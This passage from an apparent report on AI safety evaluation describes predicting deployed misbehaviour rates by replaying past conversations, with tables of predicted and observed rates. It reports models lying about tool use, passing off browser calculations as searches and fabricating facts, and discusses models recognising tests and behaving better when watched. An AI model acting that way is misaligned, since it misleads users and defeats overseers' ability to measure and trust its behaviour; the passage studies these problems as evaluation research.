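Developers can avoid choosing groups by replaying recent conversations, which already contain queries in roughly the right proportions. Williams and colleagues used conversations with GPT-5.2 to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 categories. They then ran the same grading model on about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. They had revised their method after GPT-5.4's release, but they finalized the predictions before looking at the results. The table shows half of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

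| Category | Predicted | Observed | Previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 244.0 |
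| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

Across all 20 categories, 12 predictions were too low, 7 were too high and 1 matched. The five predictions that were wrong by more than a factor of two were all too low. The largest error was a factor of 21, in the category for passing off browser calculations as searches.

Williams and colleagues also compared the predictions from replayed traffic with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Replayed traffic did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on the average score they had chosen in advance. It was more useful where behaviour changed, doing better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. It also did better than estimates based on deliberately difficult prompts in 6 of the 9 categories where those were available.

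To find the cause of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the same test system. This removed differences in the mix of queries, yet most of the largest errors remained. These errors came from differences between the test system and the real product, such as the way tools responded. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in the mix of queries were therefore a smaller problem in this case, but the two models were similar and released only months apart. The data also left out conversations with file attachments, business accounts and traffic from other companies' software.

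The mix of queries can change while a model is in use. For the typical category, the harm rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this variation, but the variation is still a good reason to replay the most recent traffic available.

Comparing the predicted and observed rates does not check the grading model, because the same model produced both. A constant rate of false flags would even make the predictions look more accurate. Suppose the predicted and observed rates would be 1 and 4 per 100,000 without grading errors, and the grading model added 5 false flags per 100,000 to each. The rates would then be 6 and 9, which differ by a factor of 1.5 instead of 4.

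Outside testers without access to private conversations can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat for each of three models. The typical error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. They warn that WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than others because it consists of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT.

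Replay is harder for agents, since a new model may take actions that the old one did not, and letting it act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the simulator had access to the original session and code, a judge model trying to pick out the real version chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about chance. When the simulator lacked this information, the judge chose the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. A simulation that passes this check can still leave out a rare tool failure that leads to harm.

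### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, which makes the measured rate too low. Williams and colleagues measured three signs of recognition in GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model classified each conversation as a test or not. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated, or for passages about how someone would check its work.

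| Sign of recognition | Alignment tests | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the conversation as a test | at least 98.9% | 5.4% |
| Model reasons about how someone will check its work | 62–76% | 0.12% |
| Model states that it is being evaluated | 1.2–27% | 0.018% |

For replayed conversations, all three figures were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real traffic. The detector seemed to rely mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions, which real conversations rarely have.

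*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also distinguishes between a model's ability to identify a test when asked and its mentioning one unprompted. Measuring the ability can overstate the problem, because a model that can identify a test may not act on it, while counting unprompted mentions can understate it, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The study adds that some recognition may be unavoidable, because many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks. Models probably do not yet perform such tasks, so being given one is a clue that it is a test.

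The resulting bias depends on which queries the model recognises as tests, not just how many. Suppose it recognises only the riskiest 0.09% of queries in the running example and answers all of them safely. The measured rate falls from 10 to about 1 per 100,000, so a low average rate of recognition doesn't show that the bias is small. But recognition biases the estimate only if it differs between testing and use. A model that also mistakes the same queries for tests after release would answer them safely there too.

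A tester could bound the bias by measuring how often the model recognizes a test on the riskiest queries, and by running those queries with and without the features that make them look like a test. Using monitors, Williams and colleagues found that this recognition influenced the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed traffic, but they did not measure how many harmful outputs it prevented. The rate of harmful outputs on real traffic after release is a more direct check, as long as the judge and the mix of queries stay the same.

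Kaur points out that a model's ability to recognize a test also limits how much evidence a clean result can provide, whatever the sample size. If the model detects the test once and then behaves safely throughout, its outputs are not independent evidence. Suppose an unsafe model has a 90% chance of doing this. It then passes at least 90% of the time, so a clean result divides the odds that the model is unsafe by at most 1.11. For a tester who began with even odds, the probability that the model is unsafe would remain at least about 47%, even after a billion clean outputs.
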